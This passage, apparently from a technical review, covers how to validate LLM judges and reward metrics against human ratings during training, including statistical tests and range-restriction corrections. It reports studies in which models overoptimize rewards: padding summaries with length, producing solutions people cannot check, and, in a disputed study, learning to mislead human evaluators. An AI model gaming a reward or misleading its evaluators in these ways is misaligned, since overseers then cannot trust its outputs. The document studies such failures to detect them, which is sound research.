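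**Change in raters.** The judge Narayanan tested agreed with SummEval's experts but hardly at all with its crowdworkers. A team that used experts for an early checkpoint and crowdworkers for a late one could see agreement collapse even if neither the metric nor the model had changed. Even the same raters may shift their standards when all the outputs are good, as listeners did in the speech tests. Mixing early and late outputs in one rating session, without labels, avoids both problems.

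### Testing whether agreement has changed

Suppose r is 0.71 among 50 outputs from an early checkpoint and 0.45 among 50 from a late one. After Fisher's transformation, the two values are 0.40 apart, and the standard error of the difference is √(1/47 + 1/47), or 0.21. The ratio is 1.95, which gives a p-value of about 0.05. With samples of this size, a developer would miss a real change from 0.71 to 0.45 about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time requires about 100 outputs from each checkpoint, and detecting a fall from 0.71 to 0.60 equally often requires about 420 from each.

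Even a clear fall in r does not show that the metric has become worse, because halving the spread of its scores also lowers r. A more direct test is to check whether the regression line has moved. A developer can fit one regression to both checkpoints, with a separate slope and intercept for each, and calculate confidence intervals for the differences in slope and intercept.

That test needs more data. If the residual standard deviation is 1 and the metric's standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.5, the difference between two slopes from 50 outputs each has a standard error of 0.32. With that sample, the test would usually miss a fall in slope from 1 to 0.5. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 160 outputs per checkpoint. A non-significant result from a small sample is therefore weak evidence that the metric still tracks human judgement as it did before, and the confidence interval shows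 how large a change remains possible.

All these sample sizes assume independent outputs. Eight outputs for the same prompt are not independent if some prompts are harder than others. If the metric and the ratings are unrelated, this grouping multiplies the sampling variance of the pooled r by

1 + (m − 1) × p₁ × p₂

where m is the number of outputs per prompt, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of variance in metric scores and ratings that come from differences between prompts. If both shares are 0.75, eight outputs for each of 50 prompts give a pooled r about as precise as one from 80 independent outputs, not 400. Rating more prompts with fewer outputs each would make better use of the raters' time, provided there are enough outputs per prompt to calculate the within-prompt correlation.

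The bootstrap accounts for this grouping if it draws whole prompts. To test a change between two checkpoints that answered the same prompts, it should take all of a drawn prompt's outputs from both checkpoints and recalculate the difference between their correlations or slopes. Errors that affect both correlations then partly cancel, as they do when two metrics are compared on the same outputs. Haznitrama and Oh used this approach for their ten translation systems, drawing the same scenarios for every system. Narayanan drew whole articles to compare the two panels, and the interval for the gap between the judge's two correlations for coherence was 0.47 to 0.60. An interval from a single training run can't show how much another run would differ.

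Testing repeatedly during training also raises the chance of a false alarm. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. A common way to monitor a judge is to repeat a 5% test every time a new score arrives. Li (2026) found in *Who Drifted* that this method raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated streams in which nothing had changed.

Li's alternative starts with one unit of money and repeatedly bets, at fair odds, that something has changed. If nothing has, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, however often anyone looks. Li had the current judge rescore a fixed set of human-labelled outputs at regular intervals. Changes in the monitored model could not affect those scores, so an alarm indicated a change in the judge. The method detected one real judge update in all 60 simulated runs, and it correctly identified the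 judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs after a change to stricter instructions. For ten planned checkpoints, it is simpler to require a p-value below 0.005 at each one, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%.

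## What experiments found when models were trained against a metric

To measure how training a model against a metric affects the quality of its outputs, some researchers have asked people to judge them. Others have used a stand-in for human judges, such as a larger reward model or an answer key. A stand-in can score far more outputs than people can, but it can't show what people would think of them.

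### Summaries judged by people

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. Hired labelers compared pairs of summaries, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trained the language models to score higher on the reward model. Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries.

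To see how far this training could go, the researchers trained several models against an earlier version of the reward model, letting some move further from the starting model than others. Labelers again compared the results with human-written summaries. Moderate training improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse while the reward model still predicted improvement. Eventually, its scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. The worst summaries were long and odd, although they still gave the gist of the posts.

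The researchers tested ROUGE as a target by generating up to 2,048 candidate summaries for each post and keeping the one with the highest score. Human-judged quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they selected by a reward model. The feedback-trained models also had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the supervised ones, although people preferred the feedback-trained models' summaries.

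The study also measured agreement on pairs of summaries written by the same model. ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57% of the time for supervised models and about 50% of the time, no better than chance, for a feedback-trained model. Stiennon and colleagues conclude that ROUGE fails to track quality as models improve. However, the labelers also agreed with one another less often about the feedback-trained model's summaries (60.4% of the time) than about those of a supervised model of the same size (70.8%).

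Agreement between labelers therefore fell by half, from 20.8 points above chance to 10.4. If the summaries had simply become more alike, and people and metrics had lost accuracy in the same proportion, each metric's margin above chance should also have halved. The table compares that prediction with the actual agreement for the two 6.7-billion-parameter models.

| Compared with a labeler's choice | Supervised model | Feedback-trained model, predicted | Feedback-trained model, actual |
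|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7B reward model | 69.7% | 59.9% | 62.3% |
| 1.3B reward model | 67.5% | 58.8% | 57.4% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 53.5% | 49.9% |
| Longer summary | 56.9% | 53.5% | 55.8% |
| Summary the 6.7B supervised model finds more probable | 54.3% | 52.2% | 47.3% |

Each actual figure has a standard error of about two points, so only the last row differs from its prediction by more than two standard errors. The predictions are also rough, because the labelers' agreement of 60.4% has a standard error of 5.9 points. A narrower range of quality could explain about half of ROUGE's fall, and chance could explain the rest. But the narrower range can't explain why the feedback-trained models scored lower on ROUGE than the supervised ones.

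The larger reward model still agreed well with human judgement on the feedback-trained model's summaries. One likely reason is that the data for the final reward models included more than 8,000 human comparisons between summaries from models trained against earlier reward models. It was still biased towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, this reward model scored the new version higher about 65% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76% of the time. Feedback training made summaries longer, and length accounted for about a third of the feedback-trained model's advantage over the supervised one.

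### Curves from a simulated rater

Measuring overoptimization in detail with human ratings would be too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. This model, whose scores they called the gold reward, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels, then optimized responses against a proxy and measured the gold reward. In both reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection, the gold reward rose at first and then fell while the proxy's score continued to rise.

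They measured the amount of optimization by KL divergence. This is the average, over the optimized model's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely that model is to produce an output than the starting model was. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the results:

- best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β ln d)

The gold reward starts at zero, and α and β depend on the proxy. A larger α makes early gains faster, and a larger β makes them fade sooner. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives the peak, which is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Best-of-n loses its whole gain by twice its peak distance, and reinforcement learning does so at about 2.7 times its own.

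For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on the number of candidates, n, and equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. The researchers chose that curve using data for up to 1,000 candidates, a KL divergence of about 6. When they then tested it with up to 60,000 candidates, a KL divergence of about 10, it also fit the new data.

These curves also show why a correlation between checkpoint averages depends on which part of training a developer samples. Suppose the proxy's score rises in proportion to d, roughly as Gao and colleagues observed, and the gold reward follows the best-of-n curve. For evenly spaced values of d, the correlation between the two scores is 0.97 from the start to the gold reward's peak, −0.97 from the peak to the point where the gold reward has fallen back to its starting value, and zero over the whole range.

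Random error in the proxy could not produce a peak under the researchers' simplest model. If the proxy score is the gold reward plus independent error, and both follow bell curves, then

expected change in gold reward = proxy's reliability × change in proxy score

With a reliability of 0.8, each one-point gain on the proxy brings 0.8 points of gold reward, however far the selection goes. Gold reward falls only if there is another cause, such as outputs unlike those the proxy learned from. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns from moderately long answers that longer is better, then keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

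Larger proxies and more data both reduced overoptimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, whereas training on the same ones four times did not. The size of the model trained against the proxy made little difference, and models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence. Penalizing KL divergence had a similar effect to stopping early and did not raise the gold reward at a given KL divergence, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

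They also calculated what would happen if developers trained a new reward model on fresh labels at regular intervals. If d is split evenly into k rounds and each round follows the same curve, the total gain is

d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

With k rounds of retraining, the highest point on this curve is k times as high as without retraining. A thousand rounds would then bring a thousand times the gain, which is implausible, so Gao and colleagues expect the formula to hold only up to some maximum number of rounds, which they did not test.

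The main limitation is that no person judged these outputs. The gold model and the proxies had the same architecture, so they may share errors that people would notice. Unlike human labellers, the gold model also labelled every pair without random error. The curves show how a proxy's scores diverge from the gold model's, but the experiment did not measure how far the gold model's labels differ from what people actually want.

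The same pattern appears in methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the standard and found that the reinforcement learning curve fitted them with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for response length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of preference comparisons but found no explicit law for the effect of that number. Developers therefore can't use the original curves to work out how many human comparisons a planned training run needs.

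### Solutions that become harder to check

An answer key gives a much more exact reward than a model of human preferences, but training on that reward can still make outputs worse in ways it does not measure. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on primary-school mathematics problems, with a reward based only on whether the final answer was correct. Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer, began to give several methods for each problem, and were largely unintelligible late in training.

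To measure the effect on readers, the researchers gave people 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. People judged solutions from the starting model reliably, but they were slower and less accurate with solutions from 3,000 and 7,000 steps into training, especially on problems the model could not reliably solve.

The researchers balanced correct and incorrect solutions so that a rise in a model's accuracy would not by itself raise the raters' accuracy. Without this balancing, a rater who always answered "correct" without checking anything would improve from 50% to 90% if the model did. For each problem, the researchers took up to one correct and one incorrect solution from each model, and each rater saw a balanced set from every checkpoint. They assigned solutions at random to 75 raters, limited each person to four hours of work, and collected 15,983 judgements. They later excluded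 four raters whose results they could not distinguish from guessing.

Two features of the design still make the decline harder to interpret. The researchers left out problems for which they had only correct or only incorrect solutions, so as a model improved, the remaining problems were likely to be harder and take people longer to check. They also asked raters to judge the whole solution, but scored them against an answer key that covered only the final answer. A rater who reasonably rejected a solution because its reasoning made no sense would have been marked wrong if the answer was right. The solutions may still have become less legible, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

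In an earlier pilot study, ten raters judged solutions from successive rounds of training in chronological order over about a month, so changes in the raters could be mistaken for changes in the models. Later models would seem easier to check if the raters improved with practice, or harder if they grew tired. Kirchner and colleagues describe the pilot as potentially flawed for this reason and randomized the order in the main study. One of the paper's headline results, that people became worse at spotting deliberately misleading solutions as model training progressed, comes only from the pilot.

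Those misleading solutions came from the researchers' proposed remedy. They trained a small model, the verifier, to recognize correct solutions. They then trained a larger model, the prover, in two roles. One role was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and the other for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted. They then trained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process. In the main study, people found solutions from the final prover rewarded for correct solutions as easy to check as the starting model's. That prover was much more accurate than the starting model, but less accurate than the model trained only on the answer key.

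The experiment also suggests a way to test a metric without using a correlation. The researchers trained new models solely to fool each verifier and counted the steps until they succeeded. Verifiers from later rounds took longer to fool. When the verifier was about a hundredth of the prover's size, measured by training compute, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers from the second round on. Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable until the fifth round. The test covers only the attacks the researchers tried, and its standard was an answer key, but it directly measures how well a metric resists models trained to fool it.

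### A disputed result on misleading answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that reinforcement learning from human feedback made models better at convincing human evaluators without making them better at the task. They tested models on answering questions about long stories and writing programs. The researchers presented the result as an unintended effect of ordinary training methods.

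Other researchers later examined the story experiment's code and found that the program cut the stories so short that, in most cases, the model lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model received the question and the model's argument but no part of the story, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right. In the rerun, trained models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, up from 88.5% before training.

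The critics then repeated one of the experiments with the full stories and a newer model that reasoned before each answer. Accuracy rose along with the reward. When they again left out part of the text but kept their other changes, accuracy was much lower, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore had a large effect but may not have been the only cause of the original result. The critics did not repeat the human evaluation, and they made only smaller checks of the programming task, where about 30% of the problem descriptions had been cut off.

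Wen and colleagues replied that training software commonly cuts long texts and that withholding the story imitated human raters who have no time to read it. Imitating such raters is a fair reason to limit the reward model's input, but it does not justify hiding the story from the model that has to answer, which then has no honest way to earn a higher reward. The experiment is reasonable evidence that training against a metric without the relevant facts can make a model more persuasive instead of more accurate, but it is weak evidence about how often this happens when both models have the information they need.

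### A judge compared with people across checkpoints

Few studies have asked people to check a judge at many points in the same training run. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did so on a small scale in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They trained chat models against reward models and used LLM judges to measure the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a trained model's response beat the starting model's. With an ordinary reward, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model began to overoptimize after about 10,000 steps, when its reward rose while its win rate slowly fell. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model failed much sooner, and its win rate dropped to zero. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model showed no clear decline, so a training run of normal length does not always lead to overoptimization.

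The researchers' own method, Preference as Reward, compares each response's reward with that of a reference response and passes the difference through an S-shaped function, so extremely high scores bring almost no extra reward. With this method, the smaller Gemma model's win rate kept improving.

Two of the researchers judged 200 pairs of responses drawn from all the checkpoints of that run. Each pair contained a response from the model in training and a reference response.

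| Comparison | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 and annotator 2 | 78.0% | 0.53 |
| Annotator 1 and GPT-5-nano | 75.5% | 0.45 |
| Annotator 2 and GPT-5-nano | 75.0% | 0.45 |

Each percentage has a margin of error of about six points, so the judge may have agreed with the annotators as often as they agreed with each other. The overall win rates were also close, at 70.0% and 71.5% for the annotators and 68.5% for the judge. But because the trained model usually won, a judge that always chose it would have agreed with the annotators nearly 70% of the time if ties were rare. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, corrects for this and shows more modest agreement.

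The check also provides little evidence about whether agreement changed during training. If the run had ten checkpoints, each would have contributed only about 20 comparisons, and an agreement of 75% at any one of them would have a margin of error of 19 points. More importantly, the sample came only from a run that went well. The annotators saw no responses from runs in which the reward and the win rate diverged, and those responses are the most likely to be unfamiliar to a judge.

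### Judges trained on older models' answers

Developers face a similar problem when they use a fixed judge on a new model. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three language models as judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. The weaker models answered 17% to 26% of difficult mathematics problems correctly, and the stronger ones 42% to 50%. Each test pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, so a judge could not succeed by identifying the better model. The study used an answer key, not human judgement, to determine which answer was correct.

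Across the three judges and three training methods, accuracy was 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on the stronger models' answers. The judges may have been out of date, but even an ideal judge could do worse on these answers, because strong models may make subtler mistakes and the problems they sometimes get wrong may be harder.

In a second test, judges trained on strong models' answers scored 0.3 to 7.6 points higher on strong answers than judges trained on weak models' answers. Both sets of judges faced the same kind of test answers, so harder answers can't explain the difference, and at least part of the loss came from what the original judges had learned. The judges trained on strong answers were also fairly good at assessing weak ones, scoring between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than judges trained on weak answers.

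Singh and colleagues compared separate models rather than following one model through training. A training run may change outputs less than a new generation of models does, or more if the model learns to exploit the judge. Their result fits that of Stiennon and colleagues, whose reward model stayed useful after training on outputs from earlier feedback-trained models.

### A reward checked against an answer key

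In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, a company tested its own judge over 100 steps of reinforcement learning, comparing rewards with an answer key throughout. At every step, a 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each of 32 mathematics problems, and the judge estimated the probability that each solution was correct. The answer key did not affect the training.

The study tested whether the judge was calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of solutions with a score of 0.8 would be correct. The developers had adjusted the judge's scores once, using 1,024 labelled answers from other models, and kept that adjustment fixed. Across groups of solutions with similar scores, the average gap between the judge's scores and the share of correct solutions was 0.074 during training, compared with 0.141 for an ordinary LLM judge built on the same underlying model. Averaged over all solutions,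 the calibrated judge's scores were 0.04 to 0.06 too low throughout the run, so there was no sign that the model was learning to inflate them.

The judge was less well calibrated when the developers trained only on the 1,758 problems that the starting model usually failed. It gave solutions an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. Calibration, like correlation, therefore depends on the sample. The judge had originally been calibrated on a mixture of easier and harder problems, and that calibration did not suit a sample in which most solutions were wrong.

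A steady average can hide this kind of error. These hard problems made up 31% of the full training set. If the judge's scores were also 0.11 too high on them during the full run, they must have been about 0.12 too low on the other problems to produce the overall gap of about −0.05. Reporting the gap separately for easy and hard problems would reveal both errors.

### Two runs that differed only in the reward

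Most evidence that a flawed metric damages a model comes from single training runs, where the data or schedule could also be to blame. *CogEvol* reports a cleaner comparison, made after its screenshot-based reward had failed on educational games. Training was repeated from the same checkpoint with the same data and schedule, and only the reward changed. A 4-billion-parameter model's score for games fell by 12.1 points with the old reward and rose by 5.8 with a new one that included a program to operate the games.

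Games made up a third of the failed run's training data, more than any other kind of page. An earlier run with few games left the games score unchanged. Training on more games did not help because the old reward measured only how a game looked, so more examples gave the model more chances to learn that looks were enough.

The new reward also scored the benchmark, which gives an advantage to the model trained against it, and the hand tests were too small to be conclusive. The correlation of 0.75 between the judges and a human rater is not conclusive either, because it measures how well the judges rank a fixed set of pages and does not show what a model will do when it trains against the judges.

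Slides in the same project had a similar problem. An LLM judge of content supplied 60% of the reward and layout rules supplied the rest, but a bug weakened the rules. At the worst point, 45% of slides had severely broken layouts. The content score had risen by 0.46 points out of 5 and the layout score had fallen by 0.31, so their average would still have risen slightly.

### Why an accurate reward can teach poorly

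Accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is an incomplete guide to which reward will produce the best model. Gao and colleagues found only weak evidence that proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well. Fu and colleagues tested an unmodified reward and five ways of rescaling it, all based on the same kind of reward model, which chose the preferred response about 70% of the time. After one pass through the training data, the trained models' length-adjusted win rates against the starting model ranged from 0% to 71%. An LLM judged those comparisons, but its errors are unlikely to explain differences this large.

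One reason is that accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. Suppose one reward gives correct responses 1 and incorrect ones 0, while another gives them 0.51 and 0.49. Both put every correct response above every incorrect one, so their pairwise accuracy is 100%. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* used a method in which a response's influence on the model is its reward minus the average reward for responses to the same problem, so the second reward produces a signal one-fiftieth as strong. Raising the learning rate does not fully solve this, because the penalty for moving away from the starting model stays the same size and outweighs the smaller reward.

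Other versions of the method divide by the standard deviation of the rewards for each problem. This restores the strength of the signal but also magnifies random error. If the scores of correct and incorrect responses differ by only 0.02, an error of 0.02 in one of them can erase the difference or double it.

Even a perfect answer key gives no signal when all the responses to a problem are correct or all are incorrect. If each of eight responses has the same chance p of being correct, this happens with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

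| Chance that a response is correct | Groups of eight with no signal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 92% |

The answer key is equally accurate in every row, but it provides less training signal as the model improves. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the responses were all correct or all incorrect in 57% of groups, which helps explain why a better judge did not clearly produce a better model. When only one of eight solutions was correct, the calibrated judge ranked it first 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the ordinary judge. The model trained with the calibrated judge solved 76.8% of test problems and the one trained with the ordinary judge solved 75.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Training on the answer key gave 76.9%, and training on random rewards gave 72.8%.

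On the hard problems, the company used a reward that combined the judge's probability with partial credit for the steps before the first error. Correct solutions received an average of 0.73 and incorrect ones 0.41, a gap of 0.32, or about a third of the answer key's. The model trained on this reward solved 74.1% of test problems, compared with 75.3% for the model trained on the answer key. This difference could also be due to chance, but a weaker signal would be expected to lower the score.

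Variation in scores helps only if it reflects real differences between responses. *CogEvol* added random amounts of up to 0.03 to the training signal so that identical judge scores would not stop the model from learning, but these amounts contain no information about quality. Partial credit can add that information. In another run on the hard problems, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* kept the answer key for correct solutions and gave incorrect ones credit for their progress. Between 42% and 51% of groups had no correct solution and would otherwise have given the model nothing to learn from. The model solved 75.7% of test problems, only 0.4 points more than with the answer key alone, so a single run of this size could not show whether the partial credit helped.

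## Correcting for restriction and designing better validation samples

A developer who has ratings only for a narrow sample can estimate the correlation in the full population by running the restriction formula backwards. Thorndike's Case II equation does this for direct restriction. If r is the correlation in the narrow sample, then

full r = (r/u) / √[1 + r²(1/u² − 1)]

Suppose a metric has an r of 0.44 with human ratings in a sample where the standard deviation of metric scores is half that of the full population, so u is 0.5. The numerator is 0.88 and the denominator is √(1 + 0.19 × 3), or 1.26, so the corrected correlation is 0.70.

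In a simpler form of the same equation, restriction multiplies r/√(1 − r²) by u, so the correction divides it by u. In the example, this quantity rises from 0.49 to 0.98, which again corresponds to an r of 0.70. This form also shows how narrow a sample would have to be to explain a given drop in r.

### What the correction assumes

The correction needs a straight-line relation between the two scores, equal scatter at every score, and selection on only one of the two. It can work well when these conditions roughly hold. Among the people who scored above 1,200 on the SAT in the data described earlier, u was 0.51 and the correlation with the ACT was 0.43. The correction gives 0.68, close to the actual correlation of 0.66 for everyone in the data.

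Case II cannot recover a correlation that has fallen to zero in the sample. In the eight-answer example, the correlation among the four correct answers is 0, and no value of u would restore it to 0.83. If selection on both scores has produced a spurious negative correlation, the correction will make it more negative.

The result also depends heavily on u.

| Value of u | Corrected r if the sample shows 0.20 | Corrected r if the sample shows 0.44 |
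|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.85 |

A developer who guesses u can therefore obtain almost any answer between "weak" and "strong" from the same ratings.

Sampling error remains after the correction and often grows. With 100 outputs, an r of 0.20 has a 95% interval of 0.00 to 0.38. Correcting both ends with a u of 0.5 widens it to 0.01 to 0.64. For an r of 0.44, the same correction changes the interval from 0.27 to 0.59 into 0.48 to 0.82. If the developer had rated 100 outputs from the full population and found an r of 0.70, the interval would have been 0.58 to 0.79. Matching that precision from the narrow sample would take more than twice as many ratings.

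### When selection was indirect

Case II usually corrects too little when selection acted on a third variable. In the earlier example with three correlations of 0.50, keeping the top half by the third variable lowered the correlation of interest to 0.41. With a u of 0.92 for the metric scores, Case II raises it only to 0.44.

Case II also corrects too little when training has made true quality more uniform. In the earlier example, this uniformity lowered a correlation from 0.70 to 0.33. The ratings had a u of 0.6, and with that value Case II raises the correlation only to 0.50.

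In *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings*, Hunter, Schmidt and Le (2006) showed that personnel psychologists had for years mistakenly used the formula for direct restriction, even though most of their samples were restricted indirectly. Using a method designed for indirect restriction, Hunter and colleagues estimated that earlier reviews had understated the correlation between general mental ability and job performance by about 25%.

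The paper also finds that the order of corrections matters. When employers select people directly on a test score, some of those hired have high ability and others were lucky on the day. Among the people hired, true ability and luck are therefore negatively correlated, at −0.47 in one of the paper's examples. The usual definition of reliability assumes that they are unrelated, so data from that group can't give a proper estimate of the test's reliability. A developer who has kept only outputs with high metric scores should correct first for restriction and then for random error in the metric, using the metric's reliability in the full population.

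Thorndike's Case III equation handles selection on a known third variable, Z. Let a and b be the correlations of Z with the metric scores and the ratings in the narrow sample, and let m be 1/u² − 1, where u refers to Z. Then

full r = (r + abm) / √[(1 + a²m)(1 + b²m)]

In the example with three correlations of 0.50, where a and b have fallen to 0.33 and m is 1.75, the equation returns 0.50. Hunter and colleagues note that personnel researchers can rarely use it because they know too little about Z. Developers often know more. For instance, if they filtered outputs by a verifier's estimated probability of correctness, they can look up that estimate for every output, including the discarded ones. Case III still fails if the filter removed all variation in Z, as in a sample where every output is correct.

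### A dispute over how much restriction there is

In personnel selection, the main disagreement is now about u. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argued that researchers had often corrected for restriction that barely existed. Without these corrections, its estimates of how well various selection methods predict job performance were typically 0.10 to 0.20 lower than earlier ones.

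Many studies in this field give a new test to people who already have the job, so the researchers know how much scores vary among employees but not among applicants. Reviewers had commonly used values of u, the standard deviation among employees divided by that among applicants, from studies that did test applicants. In some of those studies, employers had hired people based on the test itself, which narrows the range of scores severely. Hiring the top half, for example, gives a u of 0.60.

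Current employees were hired by some method other than the new test, such as an interview. Sackett and colleagues found no pair of common selection methods with a correlation much above 0.50. At that level, scores on the new test keep at least 90% of their spread unless the employer hires fewer than about one applicant in ten. They therefore recommended against correcting studies of current employees unless there is credible evidence about u, the fraction of the spread that remains. They admitted that they had used and taught the older approaches themselves.

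Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, replied that a lack of good information about restriction does not mean that no restriction occurred. They cite average u values of around 0.7 for tests of cognitive ability and 0.9 for personality tests, so one rule for every test is unlikely to be right. They add that employers often combine several measures. If the total is the sum of an interview score and a test score, it correlates at 0.71 with the test when the two scores are unrelated, and at 0.87 when they correlate at 0.50. Hiring the top half by this total would reduce u for the test to about 0.83 in the first case and 0.72 in the second.

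Depending on the choice, an observed correlation of 0.30 is left uncorrected, rises to 0.33 with a u of 0.9, or rises to 0.41 with a u of 0.7.

Sackett and colleagues are right that a value of u from one kind of study may not fit another, but leaving a correlation uncorrected amounts to assuming that u is 1. A small loss of spread doesn't guarantee a small loss of correlation, as the example with a u of 0.92 shows. Oh and colleagues suggest estimating the applicants' spread from national data on applicants for many jobs, reduced by about 10% because applicants for a single job vary less. This is better than a guess, but it still relies on applicants from outside the study being corrected.

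Developers can avoid most of this dispute by measuring u. They can run an automatic metric on every output in the target population, including those that nobody will rate. They need to measure u separately for each checkpoint or filtered data set, because selection may have affected each one differently. Having people rate a small random sample from the full population is better still, since it would reveal indirect restriction that may not show in the metric's spread. With enough of those ratings, developers can calculate the correlation in the full population directly, without a correction.

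### Two studies that cite a narrow range

Researchers who find a low correlation between an LLM judge and people sometimes attribute it to a narrow range of scores. That explanation needs evidence that the range was narrow enough to account for the low correlation.

Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge of ten business decisions written by a language model. Sixteen managers and Claude rated each decision from 1 to 5 on four criteria.

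| Criterion | Spearman's rho | Managers' average | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification quality | 0.92 | 4.45 | 3.30 |
| Constraint adherence | 0.90 | 4.66 | 3.20 |
| Agreement with the decision | 0.70 | 4.59 | 3.50 |
| Actionability | 0.53 | 4.61 | 4.10 |

The researchers attribute the low rho for actionability to scores near the top of the scale. However, the managers' average was even higher for constraint adherence, where rho was 0.90. The judge's average was highest for actionability, so its scores there may have bunched together. But the paper reports only averages, and an average of 4.10 could come from a wide or a narrow spread.

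If the underlying relation were as strong for actionability as for constraint adherence, the simpler form of Case II implies that the standard deviation of actionability scores would have to be only about 30% as large to reduce the correlation from 0.90 to 0.53. Comparing the two standard deviations would show whether it was. Chance is another plausible explanation. With ten decisions, the rho of 0.53 has a 95% interval of −0.20 to 0.88, and a rough test of the difference between 0.53 and 0.90 gives a p-value of about 0.15.

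*Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (Takami, Tateisi and colleagues, 2026) provides enough data to check a similar claim. The researchers gave 11 models questions from Japan's national school tests, and two of them and GPT-4o marked the written answers. Across models, the correlation between human-marked and GPT-4o-marked accuracy was 0.90 for science and 0.60 for mathematics, with ten written questions in each subject. For Japanese, with only four, it was zero. The researchers suggest three causes for the Japanese result: a narrow range of human-marked accuracy, the small number of questions, and GPT-4o's tendency to give models a score of zero.

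The models' human-marked accuracy varied less in Japanese, with a standard deviation of 9.7 percentage points, than in science (20.4) or mathematics (21.4). If u is the ratio of the Japanese standard deviation to that of the other subject, Case II predicts a correlation of about 0.70 for Japanese if the judge was as good as in science, and 0.32 if it was only as good as in mathematics. With 11 models, a correlation of zero has a confidence interval of −0.60 to 0.60. Restriction and chance together could therefore explain the result if the judge was only as good as in mathematics, but less easily if it was as good as in science.

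Of the nine commercial models, the human markers gave two 37.5% and the other seven 25%. Each model answered only four questions, so the 12.5-point difference was one answer that only one marker accepted. All the variation in the human scores for these models therefore came from disputed answers. The judge also made errors that a narrow range cannot explain. It rejected all four answers from each of three models, although both markers had accepted one answer from each. Two of these were the models with 37.5%, which is why the correlation among the commercial models was −0.60.

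### A sample that covers the range

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared how models describe themselves with how they behave. Three LLM judges rated 2,500 responses on five traits, such as caution and wordiness, but the human raters could cover only 300. Before collecting the human ratings, Contreras grouped the responses by model family, by the trait the prompt was meant to bring out, and by whether the judges' score was in the bottom, middle or top third. He then sampled from every group so that the 300 would span the range of scores.

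Drawing a third of the sample from each third of the metric's scores ensures that a low correlation cannot result from an accidental shortage of high or low scores. It also keeps the spread of scores about the same as in the full collection. Leaving out the middle third would raise u, the ratio of the sample's standard deviation to the full collection's, to about 1.21, and would increase a correlation of 0.50 to 0.57.

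Averaged over the five traits, the judges' ratings of the 25 models correlated with people's ratings at 0.51. Contreras also reports the reliability of each model's average human rating, which was between 0.31 and 0.62 depending on the trait. Even a perfect measure would therefore have an expected correlation of only about 0.56 to 0.79 with these averages. Readers can check both the range and the rating noise in this study, but the managerial study gives too little information to check the range.

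### Choosing which outputs to rate

The first step in designing a validation study is to define the target population. If the metric will serve as a reward, the population is the outputs the model produces for its training prompts. If the metric will help choose a checkpoint for release, the population is the outputs for requests like those users will send. The developer should also decide in advance whether the population includes incorrect outputs.

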